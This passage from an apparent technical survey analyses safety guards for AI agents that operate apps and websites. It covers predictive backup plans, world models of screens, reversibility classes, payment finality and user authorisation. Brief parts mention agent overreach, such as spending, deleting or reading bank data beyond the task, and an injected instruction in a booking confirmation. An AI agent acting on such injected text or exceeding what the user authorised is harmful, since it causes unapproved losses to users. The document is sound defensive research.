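**Claim.** Suppose the model is exact, the app starts in X, and waiting in any state in X keeps the app in X. If the guard accepts an action a in state s when f(s, a) is in X, and waits otherwise, then the app stays in X forever.

**Proof.** The first state is in X. Suppose that the state at step t, s_t, is in X. If the guard accepts the proposed action a, the next state is f(s_t, a), which the guard has just found to be in X. If the guard rejects it, the agent waits, and the next state is in X by assumption. Either way, s_{t+1} is in X, and by induction so is every later state. ∎

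A longer horizon would not change any decision if waiting never leads out of X. An agent can then stop safely in every permitted state, so S equals X, and BACKUP returns the empty plan for every permitted state, whatever the value of N. The guard also rejects no more than necessary, because it blocks an action only if the next state is forbidden.

Looking further ahead can still help with the task. Suppose a user wants two theatre tickets for at most $50 in total, and the agent first buys a seat for $30 when all the others cost $25. The guard allows this purchase but blocks a second, which would bring the total to $55. The user stays within the limit but has only one ticket. A planner that looked two purchases ahead would have chosen two seats at $25.

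The proof uses the model only to decide whether the next state is in X. The prediction can get the colours, the layout and most of the text wrong, as long as it never puts a forbidden state in X. Putting a permitted state outside X causes a false alarm, which delays the agent but doesn't affect the proof.

The check depends mainly on the assumption about waiting. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on robot control, any safe set can serve as the terminal set if every state in it has an available action that keeps the system inside, and larger sets are better. If waiting is safe everywhere in X, the whole of X can be the terminal set. This isn't true for the vehicle in the braking example, because the state with position 3 and speed 4 is within the limit but leads to a crash whatever the driver does.

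In theories of guards for software agents, stopping is usually safe by assumption or by definition. Baheri and Wei assume that halting hands control to a human and leads to a safe state from any state that is not already unsafe. They still calculate risk over a whole run of up to ten calls, because the outcomes in their model are random and small risks add up. Ray makes blocking safe by definition, because the policies in that theory apply to the external effects of the agent's own actions, and a blocked action adds nothing that could violate them. That is reasonable for an assistant that sends emails and makes payments, but it leaves out harm that arrives later without any further action by the agent.

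### A free trial

Suppose the user lets the agent spend up to $50. A website offers a free trial that costs nothing today and $120 in seven days unless the user cancels. The agent proposes to tap "Start free trial".

The state contains the total charged so far, c, and any charges due. After the tap, c = 0 and a charge of $120 is due on day 7. The limit is c ≤ 50, so this state is in X, and a one-step check accepts the tap. If the agent then stops, c becomes 120 on day 7, so the state after the tap is not in S.

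Checking more steps against the same limit barely helps, because twenty taps cover perhaps a minute and the charge is a week away. The terminal condition covers the whole week without simulating each tap, because it is about what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on.

The guard's decision to accept or reject the trial now depends on how the user can cancel it. On one website, cancelling takes three taps ("Account", "Cancel trial" and "Confirm"), so the full plan has four steps, including the tap that starts the trial. On another, the user has to cancel by phone.

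| Check | Cancel in three taps | Cancel by phone only |
|---|---|---|
| One step, spending limit only | Accept | Accept |
| Twenty taps, spending limit only | Accept | Accept |
| Terminal condition, N = 3 | Reject | Reject |
| Terminal condition, N = 4 | Accept | Reject |

For the phone-only website, no sequence of taps reaches S, so no horizon is long enough. The user could make the call, but the guard can't rely on that call in a backup plan. It can instead ask the user before the trial starts. If the user approves the $120, the guard adds the approval to the state, and the same check accepts the tap.

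On the three-tap website, the guard also limits what the agent does next. With N = 4, every later action has to leave the cancellation at most three taps away. Suppose the agent tries to open an article on a page without an account menu. Cancelling from there would take four taps, because the agent would first have to go back, so the guard blocks the action. With N = 5, the guard would allow it.

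When the agent finishes reading and reports that it is done, the trial is still running, so the state is not in S and the guard doesn't let the agent stop. If the agent doesn't cancel the trial itself, the guard carries out the three taps. If the website then ends the trial at once, the user loses six days of free access. Waiting until day 6 to cancel would avoid this, but the guard would have to be running then, and the buttons would have to be where the model predicts.

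Whether the charge recurs also matters. A single charge of $40 would stay within the limit, so the agent could safely stop after starting a trial that led to one. With a $40 monthly subscription, the second payment would push the total over the limit, so its trial would fail the terminal condition, as the $120 trial does.

If the limit counted charges already due as spent, the trial would be forbidden immediately, and a one-step check would reject it. More generally, a guard can test whether the next state is in S instead of X. Waiting never leads out of S, so the proof above applies with S in place of X, and one step is enough for safety in any app. However, this guard rejects both trials, including the one that the agent could cancel in three taps. In an app, a longer horizon therefore lets the guard allow actions that are safe only if somebody follows them up.

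### Other processes that continue without the agent

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions that a guard can prevent from those it can only observe. The guard can only observe the $120 charge, because the agent doesn't propose it and the guard therefore cannot refuse it. The guard's last chance to act comes before the charge.

A scheduled transfer has a more definite last moment for cancelling. Suppose an agent schedules the rent for Friday but enters the wrong account number, and the bank accepts cancellations until midnight on Thursday. On Wednesday, the money is still in the user's account and two taps can cancel the transfer. On Friday morning, the money may still be there, on a nearly identical screen, but there is no longer a backup plan. The state should therefore include the time. The guard also can't keep asking the agent for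 new proposals indefinitely, because the backup plan expires.

Stopping an agent does not stop the jobs it has started. If an agent launches a script that deletes old customer records, the script keeps running after the agent's window is closed. The backup plan has to cancel the job, and even that saves only the records the script has not reached. When a mistaken deletion begins as soon as the agent taps "Run", no later plan can prevent the first loss, so the guard has to reject the tap.

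Sometimes the safe choice is to let a running job finish. If a program is converting a database to a new format, interrupting it halfway may leave the database unreadable, so waiting is safe and clicking "Cancel" is dangerous. A guard that treated every cancel button as a way to safety would choose the wrong action here.

A smart-lock app is a simpler case. An agent unlocks the front door for a courier, then stops because the guard has rejected its next action, leaving the door unlocked. One tap would lock it again, but the guard has to treat an unlocked door with no agent attending to it as outside S.

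Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, also argue against safeguards that can only refuse, because refusal is "not always a safe choice". They define failure by outcomes, such as a bank balance below the user's monthly living costs, and test their own guard in driving and shopping-cart simulations. In the driving simulation, they also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. It raised the alarm too late for the car to recover, even when paired with a recovery policy that, on its own, reached the goal safely in 81.9 per cent of runs.

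*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. For the free trial, this would mean that the company running the agent has to make sure the trial is cancelled, which is easier if the guard has already found the three taps.

### WebDreamer's planning loop

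Planning with predicted screens is already common in web agents, usually without any safety limit. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, present WebDreamer, a planner that uses language models to predict what each possible action on a website would do. They name model predictive control as a common approach to this kind of planning, and WebDreamer follows its loop:

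1. A language model proposes several actions for the current page, and a second pass removes the irrelevant ones.
2. A world model describes in words what each remaining action would change.
3. Another model scores each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the planner averages the scores over several simulations.
4. The agent executes the action with the highest score, observes the real page and starts again.

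Irreversible actions are part of the motivation for WebDreamer. Agents that search by trying actions on the real website need to go back after a bad one, but, as Gu and colleagues point out, they can't simply go back after submitting an order. WebDreamer tries the actions in simulation first. But its scores measure only progress towards completing the task, so if the task is to get access to a website, starting the free trial would probably score 1. The loop is model predictive control, but it lacks the safe version's set of forbidden outcomes, terminal condition and backup plan.

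The loop improves task success. WebDreamer with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, completed 37 per cent of 100 tasks on real websites, compared with 26 per cent for an agent without simulation. *MobileDreamer* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach on phones. Its world model predicts a tree of possible screens several steps deep, and the agent reads a summary of the tree before choosing an action. This also helps the agent complete more tasks.

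A guard could fit into either loop with little change. It would remove every candidate that fails the check, and the planner would pick the highest-scoring candidate from the rest. The scores would also determine which safe action to prefer when there is no measure of distance between actions.

But the guard would need to predict further ahead than WebDreamer reliably can. Gu and colleagues found that looking one step ahead worked better than looking two or three, mainly because the simulation invented actions that seemed useful for the task but weren't available on the predicted page. These invented actions make all of a planner's candidates look about equally good. They could also lead a guard to accept the trial based on a backup plan that uses a "Cancel trial" button the website doesn't have.

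## Predicting what an app will do next

The guard's algorithm calls a model f for every proposal and every step of a backup plan. For the braking vehicle, f was two additions. Nobody can write down f for an arbitrary app, so researchers train world models on recorded examples, each with a screen, an action and the screen that followed. A world model's output can be a sentence, a list of boxes, a picture, a web page or a row of numbers, and the format affects what a guard can check.

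### Output formats

SeerGuard's model describes the next screen in words. Yu and colleagues derive this from the usual way of splitting up the prediction problem. Let o be the current screen, a the action, o′ the next screen, and z a hidden variable for what the action changes functionally. Then

p(o′ | o, a) = Σ_z p(o′ | z, o) · p(z | o, a).

The factor p(z | o, a) captures how the app behaves, and p(o′ | z, o) renders the pixels. SeerGuard replaces the rendering with a short description, on the grounds that safety usually depends on what changed, not on how it looks. In practice, the model writes the description directly without computing z separately.

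A model can describe the whole next screen or only what changes. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for both. An AI judge gave their larger model 12.5 points out of 15 for describing changes and 8.1 for describing whole screens. Describing only the change works less well when an action replaces the entire screen.

Plain descriptions omit the layout. MobileDreamer keeps it by predicting a sketch, a list of elements that each have a label, a text and a box given by its corner coordinates, such as `label=text; text="INCOME"; bbox=[96,519,239,624]`. Standard language-model training would penalise a sketch for listing the right elements in a different order or for placing a box one pixel off. Cao and colleagues therefore pair the predicted elements with the real ones so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost of a pair is

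λ₁(1 − IoU) + λ₂(−log p) + λ₃(1 − cos),

where IoU is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together, p is the probability that the model gave the correct label, cos measures how similar the two texts are, and the λs are weights. Adding this cost to the standard training loss raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.43 to 0.76. The sketches still missed about 29 per cent of the real elements.

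Diffusion models produce a screenshot by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They learned mostly from natural images and tend to garble small text. In *ViMo* (2025), the diffusion model instead draws placeholders where text belongs, and a language model then fills in the words. This makes the words legible, but the screen may still be wrong. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *AppDeltaWorld* that ViMo's screens for Chinese phone apps scored 85 out of 100 for overall visual similarity but only 14 for getting the individual elements right.

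Code2World takes a screenshot with the user's action marked on it and predicts the next screen as HTML (web page code), which a browser then turns into an image. The text comes out sharp, and a guard could search the code for a phrase such as "cannot be undone" instead of reading it from an image. However, HTML can't describe a photograph, and the model has to write thousands of tokens (word fragments) for each screen.

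AppDeltaWorld avoids writing each page from scratch:

1. It matches the current screen to a group of similar screens from the same app.
2. It looks up the action in an index of recorded transitions. For a tap, the index uses the cell of a 6 × 12 grid in which the tap lands, and lists the groups of screens that such a tap can lead to.
3. It describes the next screen in words and retrieves the HTML of the best match from those groups.
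4. It adapts this HTML to the current case, an image generator fills in the pictures, and a browser renders the page.

If the index contains no matching transition, AppDeltaWorld treats the action as invalid or the prediction as unreliable. This could be very useful to a guard, because Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter plans only where its model is accurate, and an index of observed transitions roughly shows where that is. But the index probably lacks the transitions a guard needs most, since Xu, Feng and colleagues note that recordings of sensitive operations are hard to obtain. Two small neighbouring icons, such as "Archive" and "Delete", can also fall into the same grid cell.

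AppDeltaWorld had the best overall score in that test, 73.5 against 72.3 for OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2, because it did better on layout. But GPT-Image-2 scored 91.7 against AppDeltaWorld's 79.7 on whether the predicted screen reflected the action, which matters more for a guard than layout.

Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, predict no screen at all. Their network reads the task, the screen and several candidate actions. One part scores the candidates, and another predicts a vector ẑ, a row of numbers that should match the vector z′ that an image encoder computes from the real next screen. The training loss for the prediction is

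−log [ exp(ẑ·z′/τ) / (exp(ẑ·z′/τ) + Σ_n exp(ẑ·n/τ)) ],

where n runs over the vectors of the current screen and of unrelated screens, and τ is a constant. The loss is small only if ẑ is much closer to the real next screen than to any of the others. The current screen is in the sum because models that draw screens often copy it with hardly any change, especially when the true change is large. Yu, Choi and colleagues call this the identity shortcut. It would be a dangerous error in a guard, because an action that seems to change nothing also seems harmless.

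After training, the method discards the part that predicts ẑ and uses only the scores, which makes it up to 98.9 per cent faster than drawing screens. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in real Android apps, it raised one agent's success rate from 27.7 to 40.2 per cent. Learning to score actions, without any prediction, accounted for 8.7 of those 12.5 points. A guard can't use the method in this form because it has no predicted outcome to check against a rule.

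### A world model for Office

Although Office programs respond to the same action in the same way each time, an agent can't experiment freely in them because undo is limited and one mistake can spoil a document. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a simulator for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It first describes in words what an action would change, and an image editor then redraws the current screenshot to match.

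The training data came from recordings of agents using Office. GPT-5 compared the screens before and after each action and described the change. The text model learned to reproduce these descriptions, and the image editor learned to produce the screen after the action. The researchers then refined the text model with reinforcement learning, rewarding accuracy and penalizing descriptions of the wrong length. An AI judge scored the text model's descriptions at 0.60 before training, 0.68 after the first stage, and 0.69 after reinforcement learning.

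The descriptions greatly improve the drawing. The untrained image editor scored 0.31 for rendering on-screen text correctly when given only the action. Adding a description from the untrained text model raised the score to 0.60, and training both models raised it to 0.72.

Guan and colleagues then let four agents preview the results of several candidate actions before choosing one. The predicted screenshots raised every agent's task score by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. They conclude that an agent benefits more from knowing the structural change, such as a dropdown menu appearing, than from seeing the menu's icons rendered exactly. Their evidence for this plausible claim is thin. They argue that their model helped agents more than GPT-Image-1.5 did despite producing less faithful pictures, but the fidelity scores they cite do not include GPT-Image-1.5. Screenshots also helped all four agents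 more than the descriptions alone, even though the descriptions state the structural change directly.

Giving agents both the description and the screenshot was usually worse than giving them the screenshot alone. GPT-4.1-mini scored 40.9 per cent with both, compared with 43.6 per cent without a world model. Guan and colleagues suspect that the two predictions sometimes contradict each other. A guard could treat such contradictions as a reason to reject the action.

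### How often the predictions are right

Next-State-QA tests predictions with yes-or-no questions about the next screen. The model sees the current screen and the action but not the result. *MobileWorldBench* (2025), which introduced the test, used AI models to write questions about recorded transitions and filter them, after which people checked that the remaining ones were correct and relevant. Yu and colleagues report these results:

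| Who answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.832 |
| SeerGuard's model (8 billion parameters) | 0.762 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion), on which SeerGuard's model is based | 0.702 |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion) | 0.651 |

If yes and no are about equally common, guessing would score 0.5. SeerGuard's model was trained on questions of the same kind, which probably explains part of its lead over GPT-5.1. Humans get one question in six wrong, which may be because the current screen often doesn't show enough to predict what comes next, or because some of the questions are faulty. The test also weights every question equally, whether it concerns a menu or a deletion.

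Another way to judge predictions is to test whether they help an agent. Xu, Huang and colleagues had agents propose three actions at each step on AndroidWorld. A world model predicted the result of each action, and Gemini 3 Flash chose one of the actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | No world model | Change in words | Whole screen in words | Rendered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
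| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.6 |

On AndroidWorld, every agent did better with descriptions of the change than with rendered code, and the descriptions used about a quarter as many tokens. In a separate test on single steps from recorded tasks, the stronger agents did best with code. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 46.4 to 71.6 per cent, while descriptions raised it only to 52.8. Xu, Huang and colleagues conclude that code suits familiar apps and descriptions are more robust in unfamiliar ones. However, these agents also did best with code on the unseen apps in the single-step test, so code's weakness on AndroidWorld may have more to do with long tasks than with unfamiliar apps. Diffusion images made most agents less accurate, mainly because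 the text in them was unreadable.

Predictions can also make an agent perform worse. In a more capable agent framework, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 57.2 per cent of tasks without a world model and between 51.1 and 55.2 per cent with one. The agent was often already right, and a false prediction led it to a worse action.

In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test whether the gains come from the predictions. They trained one model to rank candidate actions directly from the current screen, using the actions in recorded tasks as the correct answers. They trained a second model the same way but also gave it the predicted next screen. They then measured the probability that a correct action scores higher than a wrong one. This was 0.775 for the agent's own confidence and 0.957 for the direct ranking. Adding predicted screens changed the direct ranking's result by less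 than 0.001.

On 14 unfamiliar Korean apps, direct ranking still ordered actions better than the agent's own confidence did, while every method that used predicted screens ordered them worse. On a set of small web tasks, however, prediction helped one of the two agents more than direct ranking did.

These experiments measure progress on tasks, where the current screen usually makes the right tap obvious. They don't test whether a predicted screen helps a guard recognise a permanent loss. Still, given these results, anyone who wants to build a guard around a world model has to show that the model helps, because a classifier trained directly on dangerous actions might do just as well.

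Tang and colleagues also looked for a way to tell in advance when a prediction would improve the agent's choice. The best signal was how closely the predicted screen matched the real one, which can't be measured until the agent has acted. The world model's confidence was barely better than chance at identifying useful predictions. A guard therefore can't rely on a prediction just because the model's confidence is high.

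### Errors over several steps

A backup plan needs a prediction for each step. If each prediction is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, all ten predictions in a ten-step plan are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. For the four-step plan that starts and cancels the free trial, the probability is about 81 per cent. To get all ten steps right 99 per cent of the time, a model would need to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time at each step.

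Real errors are not independent, because some apps are much easier to predict than others. This makes the simple calculation too pessimistic. If a model is always right in half of all apps and right 90 per cent of the time in the other half, its average is still 95 per cent, but it gets ten steps in a row right 67 per cent of the time. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because tests usually measure the 95 per cent on real screens. From the second step on, the model predicts from its own output, and a flaw too small to count as an error at one step can cause an error later.

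*GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on 500 recorded phone tasks. Each world model was given only the first screen and the list of actions, and had to predict every later screen from its own earlier predictions. The researchers counted how many of the recorded actions in a row were possible on the predicted screens. With the best model, GPT Image 2, an average of only 16.7 per cent of the sequence was possible before the first failure. The test is harsh because a predicted screen can differ from the recording and still be plausible.

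The predicted screens rarely looked broken. GPT Image 2 scored 99.9 out of 100 for readable, usable screens. Another image generator, Flux.2-dev, scored 94.1 for usability and zero for progress, so its screens looked convincing but had little to do with the action. Showing GPT-5.5 the last few screens and actions made its predictions more consistent with one another but raised its progress score only from 14.7 to 15.3 per cent.

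In a second test, an agent acted freely inside the predicted apps, and the results were much better. With GPT-5.5 as the world model, the agent reached 70.9 per cent of the milestones. However, GPT-5.5 was also the agent and the judge, and an agent may navigate screens more easily when the same model predicted them.

Fu and colleagues examined 200 failures and attributed 42 per cent to missing knowledge of how apps behave, 33 per cent to small errors that grew, and 25 per cent to forgotten context, such as a saved item that disappeared. More careful drawing would not fix the largest group, because a model that has never seen how a particular website cancels trials has to guess.

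Replanning limits how much prediction error accumulates, but the decision to start a trial depends on the whole chain of predictions. If the model predicts a "Cancel trial" button that doesn't exist, the error would become apparent only after the trial has begun.

### Why safety margins do not carry over

Constraint tightening protected the vehicle from prediction errors. For an error of at most ε, the filter plans within the smaller set

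X_ε = {x : every state y with d(x, y) ≤ ε lies in X},

where d is a distance between states. If the predicted state lies in X_ε, the real one must lie in X. This works for the vehicle because nearby positions are about equally safe.

After a tap, a photo app might show either "Moved to trash" or "Permanently deleted". On a 1080 by 2400 pixel phone screen, the message might occupy a strip of 700 by 80 pixels, about 2 per cent of the total. A predicted screenshot could be right everywhere else and still be wrong about whether the photo can be recovered. By contrast, switching the phone to dark mode changes almost every pixel but deletes nothing.

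If the guard uses a pixel distance and ε is large enough to cover the difference between the two messages, X_ε excludes the trash screen, because a forbidden screen lies within ε of it. The guard then blocks every deletion, including those the user can undo. With a smaller ε, the guard can safely allow the trash screen only if the model never makes errors as large as one wrong message. None of the models above has this guarantee.

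Measuring distance in words or elements has the same problem. In Cao and colleagues' evaluation, a predicted element counts as correct if its box is in nearly the right place or if its text is nearly right. A predicted "Delete" button passes when the real button is labeled "Archive", because its position is right. A predicted price of $500.00 passes when the real price is $50.00, because only one character in seven is different. These criteria are reasonable for measuring whether a sketch is useful for navigation, but a high score gives a guard little information about safety.

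A distance that ignores appearance and is 0 for identical outcomes and 1 for different ones gives no useful margin. Tightening by any ε below 1 changes nothing, and tightening by 1 removes every state if even one is forbidden.

The tube around a planned path also depends on a controller that corrects deviations. In an app, tapping "Back" or "Home" often corrects a navigation error in a similar way, but no tap can even partly restore a permanently deleted photo.

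A guard could replace the tube with a list of possible outcomes and approve an action only if all of them are allowed. If the model can't rule out "Permanently deleted", the guard rejects the tap. The proof that the app stays in X still holds as long as the real outcome is always on the list. But there is no measure of distance to determine how long the list must be, and if it includes every conceivable outcome, the guard rejects every action. Some uncertainty also remains however good the model is, because two histories can look identical to a world model and still lead to different next screens (*The GUI Is Not the State*, 2026).

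### Predicting only what matters for safety

The one-step proof only requires the model to predict correctly whether the next state is allowed, so a guard doesn't need to predict the whole screen. This is the best answer to the problem of margins. In the photo app, the model only has to predict whether the photo can still be restored, so a model that almost never predicts a whole screen correctly could still be a good guard. This prediction also takes much less compute, because the model doesn't have to draw the screen.

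This makes dangerous errors rarer but no smaller. A wrong answer about whether the photo can be restored is still completely wrong, and there is no margin to absorb it. The guard needs a low error rate on that question, which an average over all the questions in Next-State-QA doesn't measure.

Training a model to answer this question is also difficult. Yu and colleagues could not collect risky phone operations at scale, for technical, ethical and legal reasons, so they had a language model invent many of their examples. The model also has to know the particular app, because whether a deletion is permanent often depends on the app's rules rather than anything visible.

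A narrow prediction covers even less of what the guard needs to know to check a backup plan. For the free trial, the safety-relevant fact is whether the user will owe $120 in a week. To show that the agent can prevent the charge, the guard has to predict that the account page will open, that it will contain a way to cancel and that the next page will accept the confirmation. The layout therefore matters for safety, and the guard again needs a world model that correctly predicts several screens in a row.

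## Deciding which outcomes to forbid

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter takes the safety set as given. For a pendulum, the set is simply a range of allowed angles. For an app, the rule is that there must be no permanent loss the user has not approved. No sensor measures "permanent" or "approved", so somebody has to define both terms before a guard can check a prediction against the rule.

### Classes of reversibility

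Several papers from 2026 sort agents' actions by how fully they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, leaves the world unchanged. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no inverse, but a later action, such as sending a correction to an email or cancelling a ticket for a fee, can lead to a state the user accepts. An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one whose cost is prohibitive.

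"Idempotent" is a misleading name for the class of harmless actions. An action is formally idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of emptying the trash. Only the added condition that the action changes nothing excludes emptying the trash from the class.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for software tools that agents call by name:

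- R0: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1: the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost.
- R3: recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- R4: nobody can recall or compensate for the effect.

An action belongs to R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. An action with several effects belongs to the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4.

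*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each action a reversibility score from 0 to 1. A human curator records how each tool's effect could be reversed, with a confidence w for each entry. An action with an exact inverse scores w. If the reversal works only under some condition, the action scores w when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the effect can be compensated for, the action scores w(1 − c), where c is the share lost, for example to a cancellation fee. Using something up permanently or sending something to an outside recipient scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

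With w = 0.9, compensation scores 0.81 and passes if c = 0.1, but scores 0.72 and fails if c = 0.2. The score combines the size of the loss with the curator's confidence, which a user would want to know separately. A score of 0.8 can mean either that a fifth of the value will certainly be lost or that the curator is 80 per cent confident of losing nothing.

### Five everyday actions

The table applies the three schemes to actions in typical apps.

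| Action | R0 to R4 | Four classes | POLAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive an email | R1 | Reversible | Near 1 |
| Move it to the trash | R1 | Reversible | Near 1 |
| Empty the trash | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |
| Send a message | R4 | Compensable | 0 |
| Pay | R2 with an easy refund, otherwise R3 or R4 | Irreversible once settled | 0 without a refund tool |

The schemes agree on the first three actions, provided the trash has no backup. They can disagree about which of the other two is worse. Waghmare and Sufi's definitions put a message in a worse class than a refundable payment, because nobody can take back a disclosure. Zhai and colleagues treat the message as compensable and the settled payment as irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which classifies GUI actions specifically, agrees with Zhai and colleagues on both.

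Both views of messages are reasonable. If an agent sends colleagues the wrong meeting room, a correction repairs nearly all of the harm. But if a detective had already acted on the false tip to the Philadelphia police, no correction could have fully repaired the harm. Whether a message is compensable therefore depends on its content and recipient, and a single class for all "send" actions doesn't account for either.

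A guard can avoid much of this dispute by recording the loss that remains after the best available undo. Cancelling a $200 ticket for a $30 fee leaves a permanent loss of $30. Archiving an email leaves no loss, and after a message is sent, the loss is whatever the recipient has learned from it. The guard can compare the remaining loss with what the user has allowed, which is harder with a label like "compensable" because it could mean a loss of $3 or $3,000. People would still disagree, but mostly about facts such as whether a shop gives refunds.

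### How the classifications performed

Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with the help of AI. Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's proposals in batches. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were higher for 67 of the other 73. They matched for 58 of the 68 tools drafted as R0 or R4, but for 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools drafted as exactly restorable, only one kept that class. These figures suggest that the middle classes are hard to apply, but they don't measure accuracy because the review was not independent.

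The same action can have different consequences in different programs. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, while Safari returned an empty one. All three lost a draft in a rich-text editor. A guard therefore can't class "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible, and has to predict what will happen to the current draft in the current browser.

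They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a guard using the classes would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have asked before all 29 of these actions, while a simple rule that asks before every write would have asked before 18. The guard would have asked before the other 11 because it treats web requests as a possible way to leak data. The finer classes did not reduce the number of questions on 1,209 harmless runs, where the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

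Zhai and colleagues tested a different use of reversibility, which was to handle a request that the user changes halfway through a task. Agents that started again wasted 14.6 times as many steps as agents that undid only the work from the first conflicting step onwards, and the results were similar. But the tools were simulated and already classified, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone can classify real tools correctly.

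Kang and colleagues tested POLAR as an actual guard in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of six agent models and three companies. The airline score for the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.351 to 0.462, but the retail score for the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 of the larger model's attempts to process a return, which is a common request from retail customers.

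Even the airline gain may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. Since no airline tool had one, this version blocked nearly every change to a booking. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Blocking nearly every change worked about as well as the full scoring system, perhaps because the weak agent's changes were so often wrong.

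### When a payment becomes final

The table's single entry for "pay" covers several stages. When a customer pays by card, the bank first authorises the amount, which reserves the money. The merchant can void the authorisation or let it expire, and the customer then pays nothing. Otherwise the merchant submits a capture, a request to collect the money, which later settles or fails. Even a settled payment can be reversed through a chargeback if the customer disputes it. Tapping "Cancel order" may therefore prevent the charge if done at noon, but require a refund if done that evening.

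*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates the period when a payment capture is pending, from the merchant's side. An agent has to decide whether to ship the goods, retry the capture, refund the customer or wait. It can consult four systems, including the payment processor and the bank feed, but messages to them may arrive late, twice or never.

In one case, the capture starts at second 10 and settles at second 300. The bank feed shows the settlement at second 360, but the processor's record never does. An agent that checks at second 121 finds no completed payment. If it then submits a new capture under a fresh reference, the customer pays twice, because the original still settles. Reusing the original reference would make the retry harmless. An authoritative query is also available, but it returns "unknown" until the capture settles at second 300.

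The benchmark includes 45 pairs of orders that look identical in every system when the agent has to decide, although one payment will settle and the other will fail. A policy that shipped as soon as the ledger showed a submitted capture made exactly the right decision in 65.7 per cent of all 321 tasks, the second-best result among the policies without privileged information. But it had the highest average loss on the pairs, $253.53 per order. A policy that waited for a definite answer before any irreversible action was right in 85.4 per cent of all tasks and lost $103.91 per order on the pairs. Most of that loss came from orders whose outcome arrived after the shipping deadline. The dollar amounts depend on costs that Sharma chose, but this policy stayed ahead of every policy without such a check in all 45 cost settings.

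How a guard should classify an action depends on the state, including the time and any pending payment. Suppose a checkout page freezes and the agent proposes to tap "Pay" again. The tap is harmless if the app reuses the payment reference, but otherwise it may charge the user twice. The state needs to allow "unknown" as a value, and the guard should block an irreversible action when its result depends on an unknown value. Waiting usually resolves the uncertainty, although a buyer may lose the last ticket in the meantime.

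### What the user has authorised

Perfect predictions of irreversibility would still not give a usable safety set, because people ask agents to buy things and delete files. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 were required by the day's goals and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond those goals. Three types of action included both required actions and overreach: spending, sending or publishing, and deleting. A guard that forbids or allows all actions of one of these types would therefore either block required work or let overreach through.

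The forbidden set should instead contain irreversible effects that the user has not authorised. Let R(s, a) be the set of irreversible effects of action a in state s, and let A be the set of effects the user has authorised. The variable ℓ, which records unauthorised losses, becomes 1 as soon as R(s, a) contains anything outside A.

After each action, the guard also removes from A whatever the action has used up, so approval to buy one T-shirt doesn't cover a second tap on "Place order". A vehicle's safety set excludes a wall whatever the driver wants, but the guard's safety set depends on the task, so the same tap can be permitted in one task and forbidden in the next.

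Somebody still has to work out A from a short request. *MobileGrail* (2026) proposes that the request sets the scope and that information on the screen may fill in missing details. If the user wants the hotel's address in a calendar entry, the agent may take it from the booking confirmation, but an instruction in the confirmation to forward the itinerary to an outside address does not authorise the agent to do so. Similarly, "do what Ella tells you" does not authorise a new transfer to Ella's account. The guard has to record where each detail came from so that it can check later actions against the request.

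This rule needs a further limit when a missing detail determines how much the user could lose. "Buy a white T-shirt" doesn't specify a price, so the price comes from the shop's page and could be $20 or $400. A sensible guard would have a default spending limit and ask the user about any purchase above it.

The guard also needs a separate list of outcomes that no approval can permit. In *MobileGrail*, for example, a sexually harassing message remains forbidden even if the user dictates every word and names the recipient. Private data needs its own rule, because some overreach causes no permanent loss by itself. In the supervised day, the agent read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. A guard against irreversible actions would allow this.

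### What the T-shirt label teaches

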